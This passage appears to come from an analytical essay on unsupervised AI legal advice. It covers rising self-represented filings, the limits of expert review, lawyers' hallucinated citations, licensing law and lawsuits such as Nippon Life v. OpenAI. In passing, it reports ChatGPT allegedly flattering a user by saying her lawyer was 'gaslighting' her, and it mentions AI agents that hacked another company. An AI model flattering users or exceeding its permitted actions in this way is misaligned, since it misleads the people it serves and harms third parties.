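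Most plaintiffs in the flagged complaints were new to this kind of litigation. In 79.4 per cent of these complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2 per cent of the others. It is less clear that AI is helping the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fee was waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, but self-represented plaintiffs filed about 55 per cent more cases each quarter, so the number with a waiver probably still rose by roughly 31 per cent.

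### Did chatbots cause the increase?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much of the rise in filings to AI. Filings were already rising from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. People who might once have left a case to the government may have had to bring it themselves.

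Self-representation has also risen without AI. Georgetown Law reports a 42 per cent increase between 2008 and 2012, around the last financial crisis. Law360 Pulse, using data from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, reports an increase of nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but either would mean that economic hardship alone can bring more people to court without a lawyer.

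Part of the economic explanation fits the data poorly. Georgetown Law points out that creditors sue people who fall behind on debts, and these people can't afford lawyers. That should produce more self-represented defendants, but their number in the federal courts fell from about 4,650 to 3,896 a year. Hardship could still explain why more people sue without a lawyer, as could the change in federal enforcement. This rise occurred in nearly every state, so a local cause is unlikely, but that doesn't help distinguish AI from other national causes.

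To investigate the cause, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1 per cent of the complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable and often flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and that the main evaluation of Pangram did not include legal text. The first two objections matter for people without lawyers, but Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed between 2019 and 2022, so it seems to produce few false positives on complaints.

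A bigger limitation is that the sample included complaints by lawyers, probably in a higher proportion than court records as a whole. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 as self-represented filings. We therefore can't use the 18 per cent figure to work out how many people without lawyers used AI, let alone how many sued because of it. Shah and Levy write that they do not claim a causal effect, though they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. AI probably contributed, since the timing and the kinds of case fit, but nobody has shown by how much.

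Georgetown Law is also right that Shah and Levy could have given more emphasis to the better outcomes. Plaintiffs lost less often and settled slightly more often. But judges also dismissed more cases, so losses and dismissals together fell only slightly, from about 79 to 76 per cent.

Even a firm causal result would cover only people who represent themselves in federal court, a small and unusual group. They appeared in 41,490 cases in 2025. According to Engstrom and Engstrom in *The Making of the Access to Justice (A2J) Crisis*, people and companies file about 20 million civil cases a year in state courts, most with no lawyer on one side, and tens of millions more Americans have legal problems but take no formal action. A tenant who uses a chatbot to get a repair done, or to understand a notice in time to answer it, appears in neither federal study.

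### What judges and litigants report

Some judges find AI-assisted filings easier to deal with. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, the magistrate judge who protected a self-represented man's chatbot conversations in *Morgan*, says in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) that she gets through self-represented litigants' motions faster when they are drafted with AI. She has to watch for invented cases, but she generally understands the arguments better and thinks she can help more as a result. She has also noticed that litigants who rehearse with a chatbot answer her questions confidently, whereas litigants used to mumble.

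Being understood by a judge is a benefit that win rates don't measure. Judges have to read the filings of people without lawyers charitably, but they can only do so if they understand what the person means. A plaintiff who loses after a judge has understood the case is better off in one respect than a plaintiff whose point nobody could follow. Cohen-Sasson similarly argues that being heard has value even for those who lose.

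Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop and demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth, apparently on ChatGPT's advice. Goddard explained the law and suggested a lower figure. Without her help, the plaintiff might have turned down a fair offer, and could have been worse off than with no advice at all.

Nan Zhong is the clearest example of someone with no obvious alternative to unsupervised advice. According to Law360 Pulse, he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none took the cases. He and his son used AI to write the complaints, and have since partly defeated an attempt to get one of the suits dismissed. Zhong has not won, and he is an engineering manager at Google, so he may get more out of a chatbot than most people would. But he could not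 have sued if he had needed a lawyer's approval first.

People can also draft legal papers with a chatbot and pay a lawyer only to check them. An immigration applicant in Vermont did this with Microsoft's chatbot, paying a lawyer $150, and then wrote a guide to suing the federal government over delayed applications, which other applicants shared. Shah and Levy report that self-represented cases in the state's federal court rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100. They don't say how many applicants paid a lawyer to check their papers, or how many got a decision sooner.

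### Is a chatbot better than a web search?

All these examples compare people who used AI with other litigants, or with what a judge used to see. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to give a chatbot to some of the people who ask a legal aid organisation for help and leave the others with the usual leaflets, websites and waiting lists. They could then compare what each group did and how their problems ended.

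There is little evidence from legal aid or court self-help centres on whether unsupervised advice is better than none. Georgetown Law's response mentions an earlier argument that little evidence shows that such technology helps people at all. The question remains open, because the lack of good trials is no reason to think the tools are useless.

The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues made the right comparison, between people with a chatbot and people who mostly used search engines, and the chatbot group did no better. If the same held in law, chatbots would add little for someone who is able and willing to search. But current chatbots can search the web themselves, so people using them might well do better in a similar experiment on legal questions.

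Even if a search gives no better results than a chatbot on average, it has the advantage that it can take the renter straight to the government's page, where she can see who wrote the guidance and which renters it leaves out. A friend may know less about the law than a chatbot, but is more likely to know facts that can affect her rights, such as that her landlord lives downstairs.

### Costs to opponents and courts

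The objection that unsupervised advice is better than no advice is only about whether the user is better off. Acting on bad advice also harms other people, who had no say in whether anyone checked it.

TechSpot relays the case of Donald Sauve, from Minnesota, who sued his former wife, her lawyer and a judge. A court dismissed his first, handwritten complaint in less than a month. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, produced with help from ChatGPT and Claude. Sauve could produce these cheaply, but the people he sued may have had to pay a lawyer to read them. In England, a family lawyer told the Law Society Gazette that AI has become a third party to every case.

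Courts can't easily take on more work. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it has created few new posts in decades. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warns that gains in access to justice may be lost in its delivery. If everyone can file a claim but each one takes longer to reach a judge, people with good cases lose part of that gain.

So far, the delay has not appeared. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take about as long to resolve as before the pandemic, despite the extra filings. Lawyers also add to the workload, with 23 per cent more docket entries in cases where both sides are represented or the records count the case as represented. Georgetown Law objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden at all, and this is partly fair. If a tenant is entitled to her deposit, courts exist to hear claims like hers, and her landlord could have avoided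 his legal bill by paying her.

The costs are harder to defend when the claim is hopeless, but requiring a lawyer to review every answer would be a poor way to prevent them. It would stop people who couldn't pay from bringing good claims as well as bad ones, and someone as determined as Sauve would probably ignore the requirement. Courts can limit repeated filings and order people to pay costs after a warning, as the Australian tribunal did with Khan, without deterring a tenant who has a good claim.

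### How far the objection succeeds

The objection that unsupervised advice is better than none succeeds against requiring expert review for everyone, but it does not rule out requiring review for some decisions. It is strongest when the user has no better source of help and can easily reverse a mistake, and weak when a wrong answer could lead someone to take a serious step they would not otherwise have taken.

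| Best alternative available in time | Small or reversible loss | Large or irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer or free adviser | Succeeds: review may cost more than it saves | Fails: the person can get the answer checked |
| Clear official guidance | Succeeds, if the user reads the guidance | Partly succeeds: guidance may settle a common problem but not an unusual one |
| A search, a friend or nothing | Succeeds | Depends on whether doing nothing is also dangerous |

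A tenant who has to answer an eviction claim by tomorrow and can't reach an adviser should not discard a chatbot's draft because no lawyer has read it. She could lose her home if she files nothing, while a flawed defence may at least get her a hearing. If a chatbot tells another tenant, with the same income and also no lawyer, that she can safely stop paying rent, she has a safe alternative to following that advice, because she can keep paying while she looks for help.

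Both tenants face the same stakes and have the same access to lawyers. A rule based only on whether an answer counts as legal advice would treat them alike, as would a rule that any advice is better than none.

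## What expert review catches and what it costs

Suppose the renter pays a solicitor £80 for 20 minutes to check a chatbot's answer, which says she can leave on two months' notice and will owe £2,400. The solicitor confirms that the rule is current and the sum is right. But if the answer doesn't mention that her landlord lives in the house, and the solicitor doesn't ask, the review will miss the most important fact.

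The fifth premise of the argument for expert review is that review catches enough errors at a bearable cost. Whether it does depends on which parts of the review the expert carries out.

### The parts of a review

| Part of the review | Can the reviewer do it from the draft alone? | What it involves for the renter |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sources | Yes, with access to statutes and court decisions | Confirming that two months' notice is still the rule |
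| Finding omitted issues | Mostly, if the reviewer knows the field | Noticing that the answer ignores resident landlords |
| Asking for missing facts | No | Finding out where her landlord lives |
| Judging strategy | Rarely | Deciding whether to ask him to release her first |
| Accepting responsibility | Only for what the reviewer has seen and agreed to check | Compensating her if careless advice costs her money |

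A reviewer who can't reach the client can still turn a missing fact into a condition, such as "This is right unless your landlord lives in the property." The client can then check the condition herself. This works for questions with a simple answer, but not for one like whether she could prove what her landlord told her.

Strategy can depend on knowledge that appears in neither the draft nor a legal database. A participant in the workshops run by Cheong and colleagues described a religious federal judge in Washington state and said it helps a Christian defendant to begin the sentencing hearing with a prayer.

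### What lawyers want to know before answering

Cheong and colleagues collected 33 realistic legal questions, some from a Reddit forum and others from legal practice. In each workshop the participants saw 20 of them and picked two to four. They wrote down how a chatbot should respond and what had influenced their choice, then discussed their reasons for about half an hour. From the notes and transcripts, the researchers drew up 25 considerations in four groups:

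- the user, including where they live, what help they can afford and whether their account is reliable
- the question, including the relevant facts, the area of law and how much is at stake
- the AI system, including its accuracy, confidentiality and accountability
- the effects of the answer on the user and on other people

A reviewer who sees only a draft answer learns little about the user. The participants thought lawyers should question clients instead of accepting their account, and one said of a sample question, "So many facts are missing." Advice is also useless if it assumes the user can afford to travel or hire someone when they can't.

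Most participants preferred responses that inform the user over ones that recommend an action, and nobody chose a bare content warning. Some also didn't want chatbots to predict whether the user would win or to weigh a step's risks against its benefits. A chatbot that followed these preferences would leave judgments about strategy to the renter, who is poorly placed to make them without an adviser.

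In the workshops, the researchers recorded what experts considered appropriate. They didn't test whether users do better with the responses the experts preferred, or work out how each of the 25 considerations should change an answer.

### Lawyers who did not check

The best-known failure of expert review is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata hired two lawyers to sue the airline after a metal cart hit his knee on a 2019 flight (Roberts, 2025, *Will AI hold up in court?*). The lawyers relied on ChatGPT's output when they should have checked it, and a federal judge in Manhattan fined them $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

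Large firms have more people to check a document, and most have rules about AI. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US firms, requires its lawyers to take a course before they can use AI tools. According to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), the course teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". In April 2026 the firm nevertheless filed a motion in a New York bankruptcy case with around three dozen errors, including several made-up passages attributed to real cases.

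A Sullivan & Cromwell partner apologised to the judge for errors in a court filing and admitted that the firm had not followed its AI policies. The firm's standard review had also missed the errors before filing, as Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports, and opposing lawyers found them.

A month later an English judge criticised Pinsent Masons, a large international firm, in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026). The firm had asked the court to replace an insolvency practitioner who was changing jobs and to release him from liability for his past work. Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. In reply, the firm quoted a paragraph of the insolvency rules that expressly gave the court this power.

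Mullen was surprised, because he knew that chapter of the rules and didn't remember any such paragraph. He looked it up on the government's legislation website and in a textbook, and found that the real paragraph was about who may apply to replace an administrator. When he asked the firm to explain, it claimed in a second letter that the words were a summary and "not intended as a direct quotation", which he found impossible to accept.

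The Law Society Gazette reports that a junior had used AI for both letters without the knowledge of the lawyers responsible for the case. The AI tool had repeatedly reminded its user to check citations against authoritative sources. Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* adds that the judge criticised a partner and a solicitor for not checking the junior's work.

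Anyone could have used a free website to show that the quotation was false. The judge's expertise mattered because it made him doubt a paragraph that looked genuine. The renter could look up a rule just as easily, but she would have no similar reason to doubt it.

Even senior lawyers can fail to check AI output. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) mentions a King's Counsel in Australia who apologised for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case.

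None of these cases shows how often lawyers catch errors, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public record. Most of them also involve lawyers who didn't check, so they are weak evidence of how well careful checking works. Sullivan & Cromwell's case is more worrying because its review process missed the errors.

Court cases also show only some of the kinds of error that review misses. Alex Smith of the software company iManage points out in the Gazette that opponents tend to catch errors in court, while a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until something goes wrong. A mistake in the renter's notice could go unnoticed until her landlord disputes it.

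### Automation bias and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output and stop looking for signs that it is wrong. GIPA's *The evidence underneath* summarises an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which nearly 1,400 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong.

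On these figures, the AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. But a reviewer's job is to catch wrong answers, and the AI made people do worse when it was wrong. The effect may be smaller for a solicitor who checks answers in a familiar field. John and colleagues surveyed law students and left the question of whether professional experience reduces automation bias to future research.

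IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes interviews with 16 leaders of commercial law firms. The researchers concluded from them that dependence on AI is impairing judgment, particularly among junior lawyers. The interviews are evidence that senior people in the profession are worried, but they can't measure how much judgment has been impaired.

Lack of time makes careful checking less likely. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they had not checked AI-generated citations because they lacked time. Judge Mullen accepted that the junior at Pinsent Masons had been under pressure, but wrote that "none of that excuses a failure to check", according to the Law Society Gazette.

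Checking takes longer when a model cites more cases. If a solicitor spends five minutes on each of ten decisions, the work takes 50 minutes and costs £200 at £240 an hour, which is more than the renter's £80 check could cover.

Software can do some of this work. The GPT-5 program that Liu and colleagues built found 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misdescribed decisions, but also produced many false alarms. It needed an average of 15.3 steps for each short extract, and it sometimes failed because it had no access to commercial databases. It also found citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before LLMs existed.

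### Trials with law students

Experiments avoid the main problem with court records because researchers can count errors in every participant's work. An early trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested 127 law students with two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval. The six tasks included writing to a client and analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, with the conditions randomised (Law Quadrangle, 2025).

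LawSites (2025) gives these results from the first version of the paper:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, where significant | 8–15% | About 10–28% |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks, mostly by making the writing clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The clearest gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document that the researchers supplied. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract students had to draft.

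If every student completed every task, each tool was used for 254 pieces of work, with about four hallucinations per 100 pieces for o1-preview and one per 100 for Vincent AI. The first version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* states that students who used Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI. Retrieval may therefore help reviewers as well as users, although the numbers are small and the tools are now old.

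Better presentation could make review harder. If AI makes weak analysis as tidy as strong analysis, supervisors can no longer use bad writing as a sign that work needs a closer look.

A later trial by Bednar and colleagues comes closer to testing review. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students summarised unfamiliar legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. Students who used AI for the summary did 50 to 70 per cent better on that task than the others. They also did better at applying the law afterwards, when nobody had AI.

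According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos tended to improve, but some of the stronger ones got worse, apparently because students accepted changes that damaged a good analysis.

Part of this pattern could be chance. A student who got a lucky high mark for the first version would tend to score lower the second time with or without AI, and the study had no group that revised without it. The researchers still advise lawyers not to use AI "under artificially tight time constraints or when cognitively fatigued", which is good advice for reviewers too.

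Both trials tested students who used AI in their own work. Neither measured how many errors a practising lawyer would find in advice a client got from a chatbot, and the fifth premise depends on that figure.

### Cheaper ways to involve an expert

People can get expert help without a full consultation. The costs below are illustrative and assume an expert's time costs £240 an hour.

| Arrangement | Who asks for missing facts? | Cost per person |
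|---|---|---|
| One-hour consultation | The solicitor | £240 |
| Fixed-price check of a finished draft | Nobody, unless the price includes questions | £80 for 20 minutes |
| Legal aid staff approve a tool's standard answers | The tool, if staff have told it what to ask | £2.40, if ten hours of work serve 1,000 people |
| A regulated firm runs an automated service | The service, within its field | The firm's fee |

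A **fixed-price check** suits someone who has already prepared a document and is about to do something hard to reverse, such as file a claim. The applicant in Vermont who paid a lawyer $150 to check AI-drafted immigration papers used an arrangement like this. Because the price is fixed, the lawyer has a reason to consider only what is on the page. The renter could get more from a 20-minute check by attaching a short list of facts, including when she signed, who lives in the house and what she and her landlord have agreed. The solicitor might then notice a problem without having to interview her.

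Legal aid staff could oversee a tool by approving its answers to common questions and choosing which facts it collects, as the designers of JusticeBot did. One expert's work would then benefit everyone with the same problem.

Approval in advance is not enough if a tool writes a new answer for each client. *Formal Opinion 512*, ethics guidance from the American Bar Association, requires lawyers to verify all AI outputs, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Under a strict reading, a legal aid lawyer could not supervise a chatbot by checking only some of its answers, so the chatbot would save much less of the lawyer's time.

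Staff also need help to use the tools well. AI World describes a field study by Chien and Kim of 91 legal aid lawyers, in which those who got personal support reported better results. These self-reports do not measure errors in the clients' cases.

Garfield, a regulated English firm with an automated debt recovery service, has named solicitors who are responsible for every document, even if they eventually read only a sample. Suppose such a service sends 1,000 letters, 20 of which contain the same fault, and a solicitor reads 100 at random. The sample has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one faulty letter, but on average 18 of the 20 faulty letters go out unread.

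If the solicitor notices the fault, the firm can look for it in the other letters, correct them and compensate clients who have lost money. Sampling is much less useful against a fault that appears only once, since the solicitor has a 10 per cent chance of reading that letter. Sampling is therefore better suited to a narrow service that produces similar letters than to a general chatbot, whose errors are likely to be more varied.

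### Does review still help once models match lawyers?

Models did as well as lawyers on some of the legal tasks Vals AI compared, so paying a lawyer to check their work may seem pointless. A lawyer who is less accurate than the model could make the answer worse.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer corrects half of the 20 wrong answers. Review increases the number of correct answers only if the reviewer makes fewer than 10 of the 80 right answers wrong. If the chatbot gets 98 right, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors adds only one correct answer, and making one right answer wrong cancels that gain.

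The cost of each correction also rises as corrections become rarer. At £80 a check, reviewing 100 answers costs £8,000. If the review leads to ten corrections, each costs £800, which is a good price if each saves someone as much as the £7,200 the renter could lose. If it leads to only one, that correction costs £8,000, which is more than the renter could lose.

This is a sound argument against paying for the same check on every answer as models improve. It is weaker for questions where lawyers still have an advantage. Scott reports that in Vals's research test, the lawyers beat the AI tools on four of the ten question types, by an average of nine percentage points. These questions depended more on context and judgment or involved the law of several jurisdictions.

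A score of 98 on a test also wouldn't mean that 98 per cent of users get the right answer, because tests usually supply the facts and users often leave some out. A solicitor who asks the renter where her landlord lives can therefore improve the answer even if the chatbot is better at tenancy law. But chatbots can also prompt users for missing facts, and if they come to do this as well as solicitors, it will no longer be a reason to pay a solicitor.

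Lawyers are responsible for their advice whether or not it is more accurate than a model's. Participants in the workshops run by Cheong and colleagues pointed out that professional rules and negligence law cover even a lawyer's informal suggestions.

However, someone can accept responsibility for an answer without reading it first. A regulated firm with an accurate tool could promise to compensate clients for the tool's mistakes and reserve its solicitors for unusual cases. The renter would then have someone to claim against if the answer was wrong, without paying £80 for a check that would probably find nothing.

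## Licensing law and the liability of AI companies

In England, a neighbour with no legal training can charge a renter for advice on whether she can end her lease early, but doing the same in Illinois could put the neighbour in contempt of court. Chatbots answer such questions in both places, and courts have yet to settle whether the companies behind them need a licence or have to pay when the answer is wrong.

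### Where advice requires a licence

Pierga (2026) explains in *GPT, Esquire* that every US jurisdiction reserves the practice of law to licensed lawyers, to protect the public from incompetent advice and preserve the integrity of the legal system. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed person who practises law for someone else commits the unauthorised practice of law. The definition of legal practice can be very wide. In Illinois it includes "all advice to clients" on legal matters, even those that never reach a court, according to the decisions that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

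In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only a short list of activities for authorised people: appearing in court for someone else, conducting their litigation, doing certain property, probate and notarial work, and administering oaths. Immigration advice has its own rules. An unlicensed adviser can therefore tell the renter whether the clause in her lease binds her, but can't run a court case against her landlord for her.

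### Do the rules protect clients or lawyers?

Licensing rules also benefit lawyers by keeping out cheaper competitors. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes a history that fits both explanations.

In the mid-1800s some US states let almost anyone practise law. In 1842 New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused to accept a legal brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant. The court did this to protect the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

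By the late 1800s, corporations were doing legal work without lawyers and competing with them for business. In 1917, Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The timing suggests that the ban was partly meant to protect lawyers' income, but such a rule can also protect clients.

The effect of restricting legal advice to licensed lawyers depends on whether the client can afford one. If she can, the restriction may get her better advice at a higher price. Otherwise she brings lawyers no income with or without the restriction, and it protects her only if bad advice would be worse than none.

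It is hard to measure how much harm unlicensed advisers do in England. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, generally can't take complaints about unregulated advisers, so their mistakes leave fewer records.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon filed its lawsuit in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. Almost everything in it about Graciela Dela Torre's conversations with ChatGPT is an allegation that no court has tested.

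Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Nippon approved her claim in 2019 and stopped paying in 2021. She gave up any further claims in the settlement that she later regretted. According to the complaint, her lawyer wrote on 7 January 2025 that she could not reopen the case, and she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT allegedly said that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, by 22 January, had filed a motion to reopen the case.

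If the exchange happened as Nippon describes, the reply looks like sycophancy. It addressed the lawyer's motives and her feelings, but she needed to know whether he was right about the law. The judge's refusal to reopen the case confirmed that he was.

Nippon counts 30 more filings in the closed case and nearly 60 in a second lawsuit, where she added the insurer as a defendant in March 2025. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft all of them. One demanded proof that Nippon's lawyer, who had asked for more time after an accident, was unfit to work. Another contained the "Carr v. Gateway" citation. Nippon is seeking $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

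In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the lawyer Eran Kahana writes that courts found that Dela Torre's dozens of motions served no legitimate purpose. In the complaint, however, it is Nippon that describes the motions this way. The complaint reports narrower findings by the court, namely that the settlement is valid and that her second thoughts are no reason to reopen the lawsuit.

Nippon makes three legal claims against OpenAI.

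| Claim | What Nippon has to show | A difficulty for Nippon |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it, without justification | She told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case before ChatGPT allegedly advised her |
| Abuse of process | She used the courts for an improper purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | OpenAI may not have known her purpose |
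| Unauthorised practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | Illinois wrote the statute for unlicensed individuals |

On the third claim, the Daily Journal points out that the Illinois statutes refer to a "person", which ChatGPT is not. Nippon addresses this by suing OpenAI. Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law was the obvious law to use, but Nippon relied on the older statute.

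Kalish believes a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Pierga reaches a similar conclusion from *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*. In that case, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone seeks and receives a lawyer's advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The comparison is loose, because that test determines when a lawyer owes duties to someone, not when an unlicensed person is practising law.

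### OpenAI's reply

The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that OpenAI told Law360 the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

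OpenAI also described ChatGPT as a research aid that "advances access to justice". Kalish criticizes the company for promoting ChatGPT's usefulness in legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a book of legal forms helps people represent themselves without having any legal skill. But the comparison gives OpenAI only limited support, because a form book can't read a letter from someone's lawyer and tell her that he is manipulating her.

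Nippon responds that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. It argues that the company showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cites research on how AI agents persist and adapt in ways the law associates with intent, and OpenAI's own statement that the agents that hacked another company were "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the outcome.

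The hacking incident is weak evidence for Nippon, because the way agents pursue a goal in a security test has little bearing on whether OpenAI wanted anyone to break a settlement. The monitoring argument is more relevant, but software that scans chats for abuse may process a conversation without anyone at the company learning of the settlement.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and there seems to have been no ruling since. If the court refuses to dismiss the case, the claims can proceed, but the court will not have decided whether Nippon's account is true.

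### Defective design instead of unlicensed practice

Kahana would treat OpenAI as the manufacturer of a product and ask whether the product has a design defect, meaning that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. He thinks Nippon is asking the wrong question, because on this view it doesn't matter whether software can practise law. A disclaimer wouldn't protect OpenAI, because a manufacturer can't disclaim liability for a defect that makes a product unreasonably dangerous.

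Under his alternative design, the system would refuse to give legal conclusions tailored to a user's situation, record how it reached any output on a legal question, and state what information it lacks about the jurisdiction and the stage of the case. An outside body would certify systems that met these conditions, and certification would reduce the developer's liability.

The weakness of this design is that the system refuses to draw tailored legal conclusions, even correct ones. Kahana says ChatGPT's mistake was drawing such a conclusion when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. But "your lawyer is right, and you can't reopen this case" is also a tailored legal conclusion, and it was the one answer that would have helped her. The system also couldn't tell the renter that she can leave on two months' notice. The third part of the design, stating what the system doesn't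 know, would disadvantage users much less.

It is unclear whether product liability law applies. Kahana acknowledges that no court has applied it to generative AI in this context. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI is arguing in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

The kind of loss can also prevent a claim. US product liability law generally compensates people for injury and damaged property, not for purely financial losses like Nippon's legal fees. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, expressly covers software, but it too limits compensation to injury, damaged property and lost data. A tenant who overpaid her rent by £7,200 could not use it to recover the money.

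### A user who sues over his own loss

Nippon is an unusual victim of bad legal advice because it had not asked for any. A lawsuit from November 2026 is closer to the usual concern behind this argument. Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old tenant in Denmark, was in a dispute with the company that managed his home, which wanted him to remove one of his two dogs and which he thought owed him money. Proto Thema's *ChatGPT* reports his allegation that ChatGPT assured him Danish law allowed him to withhold rent without risking eviction, and wrote the letter announcing that he would stop paying.

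Elmfelt stopped paying for three months and lost his home in June 2026. He says he slept outdoors with his dogs near a rented car. He is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, and no court has ruled on his allegations.

His case shows a limit of liability as protection. Even if he wins, the money will come long after he needed somewhere to live.

Similar questions are arising in medicine. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. The parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Such cases may settle whether AI companies are liable for advice before cases about legal advice do, because a claim over a death does not face the obstacle to claims for purely financial loss.

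### Advertising, terms of use and new laws

The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against DoNotPay, a seller of automated legal help, without relying on licensing law. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the output matched the work of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The final order, from February 2025, forbids the company from claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. A company that made no such claim could give the same advice without breaking this kind of order.

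OpenAI's usage policies ruled out offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person's review as early as 2023. Nippon claims that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, and treats the delay as a sign of the company's complicity. Kahana reads the 2025 change as recognition of the risk. Given the earlier policy, the change is weak evidence for either reading.

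The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 terms as prohibiting the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice and for drafting court documents. That description is broader than the current rule, which does not stop people from asking about their own cases.

US state legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New York's Senate Bill S7263 is the most relevant to legal advice. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for a substantive answer that would amount to unauthorised practice if a person gave it, and would let users sue for their losses. The owner could not avoid liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The bill does not seem to have become law.

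On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that, among other things, bars chatbots from claiming a professional relationship with users, but it protects only minors, as The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains. California's SB 574, signed in September, prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI from January 2027 and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output, according to Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026). It places no such duty on a tenant who consults a chatbot or on the company that provides it.

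The final EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case, or if they are used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. This category does not include chatbots that advise consumers about their own legal problems. The maker of such a chatbot generally has to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, but none of these duties requires a lawyer to check the advice.

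### What each approach does for someone who can't pay a lawyer

A chatbot might correctly tell one tenant who can't afford a lawyer that she can leave her lease early, and wrongly tell another in the same position that she can safely stop paying rent.

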